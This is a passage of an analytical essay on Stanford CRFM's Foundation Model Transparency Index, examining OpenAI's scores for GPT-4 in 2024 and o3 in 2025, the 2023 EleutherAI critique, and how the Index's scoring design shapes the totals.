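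That access has almost certainly ended. OpenAI's *Deprecations* says the company announced on April 22, 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4 in the API on October 23. By mid-November, OpenAI had removed the model from its list of upcoming shutdowns. *OpenAI API models*, on the tracking site endoflife.date, also gives October 23 as the end date, though it may be repeating the announcement. OpenAI had already shut down the March 2023 launch snapshot of GPT-4 on March 26, 2026.

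OpenAI followed its policy of giving at least six months' notice for generally available models. Researchers had time to finish their experiments and save the model's answers, but only if they knew which questions they would want to ask later.

Without access to GPT-4, outsiders can no longer check the published results, even though they still have the benchmark questions and the printed prompts for intentional harm. They also cannot find out whether a fault they discover in a newer model was already present in GPT-4. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as a substitute, which is reasonable advice for a business moving its software but does not help anyone replicate a GPT-4 experiment.

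OpenAI writes that some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by arranging dedicated capacity, and refers them to its sales team. It doesn't say whether this applies to GPT-4 or what it costs, so independent researchers can't count on it.

Six of the 14 developers in the May 2024 edition had released their models' weights, and people who downloaded them can keep testing the models as long as they have the hardware. OpenAI never released GPT-4's weights, so it did not receive the third point for access.

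## What a score of 49 measures

OpenAI scored 49 points, placing 11th of the 14 developers in the May 2024 edition. The mean was 58, and scores ranged from 33 for the startup Adept to 85 for the group behind StarCoder. OpenAI's closest competitors did about as well, with Anthropic scoring 51 and Google 47. Gaps of two points mean little because CRFM's two scorers often disagreed at first.

In October 2023, OpenAI had come third of ten with 48, 11 points above the mean. It fell behind because other developers disclosed more. Bommasani and colleagues found that the eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average, while OpenAI gained one. AI21 Labs raised that average by gaining 50, but the other seven still gained between 14 and 15 on average.

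OpenAI could have disclosed more about GPT-4, even though it was the same model in both editions and OpenAI had no new launch documents to draw on. Meta and AI21 also kept their models, Llama 2 and Jurassic-2, and both raised their scores. Meta gained six points. AI21 made its gain partly by publishing Jurassic-2's first model card, a short document on a model's properties and limits, and an estimate of the carbon emissions from training it.

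### Where OpenAI lost points

OpenAI was close to average on everything except what went into GPT-4.

| Group | OpenAI | Average developer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 7 of 32 (22%) | 15 (46%) | −8 |
| Model | 20 of 33 (61%) | 20 (61%) | 0 |
| Downstream | 22 of 35 (63%) | 23 (65%) | −1 |
| Total | 49 | 58 | −9 |

OpenAI scored furthest below average on computing and labor, by about 2.5 points each, followed by data, by 1.4 points. The labor comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI because the StarCoder group, Microsoft and Mistral scored well by reporting that they used no outside data workers. Without those three, the labor gap shrinks to 1.5 points.

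Developers also differed far more on upstream indicators than on the rest. The standard deviation was 8.8 points upstream and 3.6 in each of the other two groups. The StarCoder group earned all 32 upstream points and Adept earned one. A developer's overall rank therefore depended mostly on how much it disclosed about data, labor and computing. A reader would learn very little from OpenAI's 11th place about how well it had documented GPT-4's risks.

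### The 2023 critique

Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron criticized the first edition at length in October 2023 on the blog of EleutherAI, a nonprofit group that builds open language models. They had a stake in the matter because each had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open model they thought CRFM had scored too low, or belonged to an institution involved in it.

Their main objection was that the Index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They wrote that machine learning researchers generally consider work more transparent if its data, model and evaluation procedures are open to everyone. They cited GPT-4's score as an example of one that was too high. It had received half the available points in both methods and basic facts about the model, despite "disclosing no non-trivial details" about how OpenAI made it. They thought GPT-4 would score 0 on an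 index for researchers and far less than 48 on one for regulators.

CRFM gave GPT-4 the same half marks in May 2024, so the objection still applies. The objection is correct about the basic facts, since any customer could learn GPT-4's input and output types by using it.

The objection is weaker on methods. OpenAI gave real detail about the classifier that rewarded GPT-4 for following written rules, though not enough for anyone to repeat the training. A total of 0 also seems too low by the critics' own standard, because GPT-4 earned the point for having capability tests that outsiders can reproduce.

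The critics calculated that releasing a model's weights and training data directly earned only 3 of 100 points. CRFM replied that developers who release weights score on six indicators, including the change log and the deprecation policy. The critics pointed out that GPT-4 had earned five of those six without releasing its weights. GPT-4's shutdown has since strengthened their case, because the weights would have been far more useful to researchers than the deprecation policy, yet the Index gives one point for each.

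They also denied that writing about possible harm makes a company more transparent, and compared it to a gun company handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. This objection holds for a general list of dangers. But OpenAI also acted more like a gun company that publishes how often its own guns misfire, because it showed what GPT-4 wrote in response to dangerous requests, including answers from the early version that the public could never use.

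Another worry was that companies would game the Index by hiring people to write documents, which would favor large, established firms. The May 2024 results don't fit this well. An open project came first, while Google came 12th and Amazon 13th. OpenAI missed easy points, such as the one it could have earned by stating that it had no redress mechanism.

Finally, the critics found factual errors. CRFM had marked BLOOM-Z down for not naming the owner of its computing hardware, although the paper linked from its documentation named the owner. The critics rescored the model at 85, compared with CRFM's 53. Asking developers for their own reports was a sensible remedy, but it did little for GPT-4, whose score still depended on what CRFM had found itself.

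### CRFM's defense and the limits of one-point scoring

CRFM had conceded some of this from the start. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2023 that transparency "does not equate to responsibility" and that companies can game it. The critics complained that CRFM listed these problems and then built an index that had all of them.

CRFM's better defense is that Bommasani and colleagues wanted the Index to serve researchers and also to help journalists, policymakers, investors and customers put pressure on companies. A business that builds a product on GPT-4 may care more about how OpenAI handles new versions than about how it trained the model. This answers the complaint about commercial questions well, at least for OpenAI, which sells access to its models. But it doesn't justify giving points for facts that all of these people already knew.

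The total is also harder to interpret because it serves several audiences. Naming Microsoft Azure earned OpenAI as much as disclosing the amount of computing would have. The index gives no partial credit, so OpenAI's vague sentence about licensed data got a zero, as it would have if OpenAI had written nothing. Some companies asked CRFM to mark certain indicators "not applicable" because of their business models, but the scoring had no such option.

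The total also depends on how finely CRFM divides each subject. OpenAI lost 15 points with one sentence about competition and safety because CRFM had spread the withheld information over 15 indicators. If CRFM had used five broader indicators, OpenAI would have lost five points for withholding the same information. In 2024, CRFM had a separate indicator for each of five basic facts (input types, output types, components, size and architecture), and GPT-4 earned two points. In 2025, CRFM combined them into a single indicator that requires all five facts, so the same disclosure would earn nothing.

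OpenAI met 49 of CRFM's 100 conditions, some of them very easily, so the score doesn't mean that the company disclosed about half of what people need to know about GPT-4.

### The December 2025 edition

The third edition, the latest listed on the Index's website, came out in December 2025. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. They acknowledged that earlier editions had given points for disclosures "that were not useful", such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation". They also now required open-source code and prompts for a test to count as reproducible. Both changes bring the Index closer to what its critics wanted in 2023.

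CRFM contacted 23 companies and received seven reports, half as many as the year before. It prepared reports on six other companies itself. OpenAI submitted one of the seven, on its reasoning model o3 (Stanford CRFM, 2025).

OpenAI scored 35, down 14 points, and the mean fell to 41. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the university's announcement of the results, mentions the new criteria but still treats the lower scores as a loss of transparency. The scores alone can't establish that, because CRFM changed the indicators and raised its standards. OpenAI's rank improved from 11th of 14 to 7th of 13.

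The mean also fell because CRFM scored a different set of companies. The nine companies in both editions dropped by only about six points on average, from 55 to 49. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged less than 22, and the StarCoder group, which had scored 85, was no longer included. Despite the stricter indicators, IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the Index's history, and Writer also improved.

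CRFM's accounts differ on whether OpenAI or Meta ranked last among the six developers that appeared in all three editions. On the Index's results page, Bommasani and colleagues say Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second to "the 5th and 6th", which would put OpenAI last. Wan and colleagues put Meta last, which matches the scores of 31 for Meta and 35 for OpenAI. The results page probably lists each pair of ranks in numerical order, regardless of the order of the names, because it also reverses the 2023 ranks of AI21 and Anthropic.

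### What OpenAI disclosed about o3

OpenAI answered 50 of the 100 questions in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, compared with one in the previous edition's GPT-4 report. All 35 points it scored in the newer report came from those answers.

o3's 35 and GPT-4's 49 also shouldn't be compared directly because CRFM had found nearly all the evidence for GPT-4's score, while o3's score depended on how well OpenAI answered. In GPT-4's entry on enforcing the usage policy, for example, CRFM had found and credited the passage about classifiers, reviewers and bans. For o3, OpenAI wrote only that the model can refuse to use its image tool if a prompt may break the rules, and it got no point. The missing point doesn't necessarily mean that the public had lost any information.

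The results by group resemble GPT-4's. OpenAI earned 13 of the 30 model points, just under the average of 13.8, and 21 of the 36 downstream points, above the average of 17.8. It earned 1 of the 34 upstream points, below the average of 9.2, for naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it.

GPT-4 had earned seven upstream points, and some of the difference arose because OpenAI disclosed less about o3. OpenAI had described GPT-4's training stages and the purpose of each. For o3, it mainly offered a sentence about using ten times as much computing in reinforcement learning, which CRFM did not find substantive. OpenAI also left the question about its computing provider blank, although nine of the 13 companies earned that point. These indicators had changed little since 2024.

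OpenAI lost other points because the criteria became stricter. It again reported filtering harmful material and personal information out of its training data. That disclosure had earned points for GPT-4, but the new indicators require a description of every data processing step. OpenAI also scored zero on all four indicators for information about the model itself, though GPT-4 would almost certainly have done no better under the same rules.

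The main gaps were the same as in the GPT-4 report. OpenAI did not disclose:

- the size of its training data or where the licensed data came from
- what its data workers earned or where they lived
- any of the nine facts about computing, including energy and emissions
- o3's size or architecture
- how many people used o3, or in which countries

The blanks on energy, carbon and water are the hardest to defend. Under the new rules, a developer that can't get these figures from its computing provider earns the points by explaining what it lacks and why. OpenAI either had the figures and chose to withhold them, or lacked them and passed up three points it could have earned by explaining that.

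OpenAI improved its disclosures about risk. It published results for versions of o3 with and without safety training, a comparison that outsiders could not make for GPT-4. Anthropic and IBM were the only other companies to publish evidence of how well their mitigations worked. OpenAI named several outside testers, including the nonprofit METR and the US and British government institutes for AI safety, but it got no point for testing before release because it didn't disclose the terms of the work or whether any payment was involved. Outsiders still couldn't repeat all the risk tests, since OpenAI's public code didn't seem to cover some of them, such as the simulated attacks on computer networks.

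Anthropic's results suggest that OpenAI could have disclosed more without falling behind its competitors. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic met every indicator OpenAI met except two, on bug bounties and on keeping and deleting data. Anthropic scored 46, so it must have earned 13 points that OpenAI did not. Few of these were upstream, where Anthropic earned at most three points.

When asked again about detecting machine-generated content, OpenAI gave a less informative answer than before. It had admitted that it could not detect GPT-4's text. For o3, it described the metadata attached to images from DALL·E 3, a separate image model, and did not mention text. Stanford CRFM awarded the point, although the indicator concerns content "generated by this model" and CRFM's list of models gives text as o3's only output.
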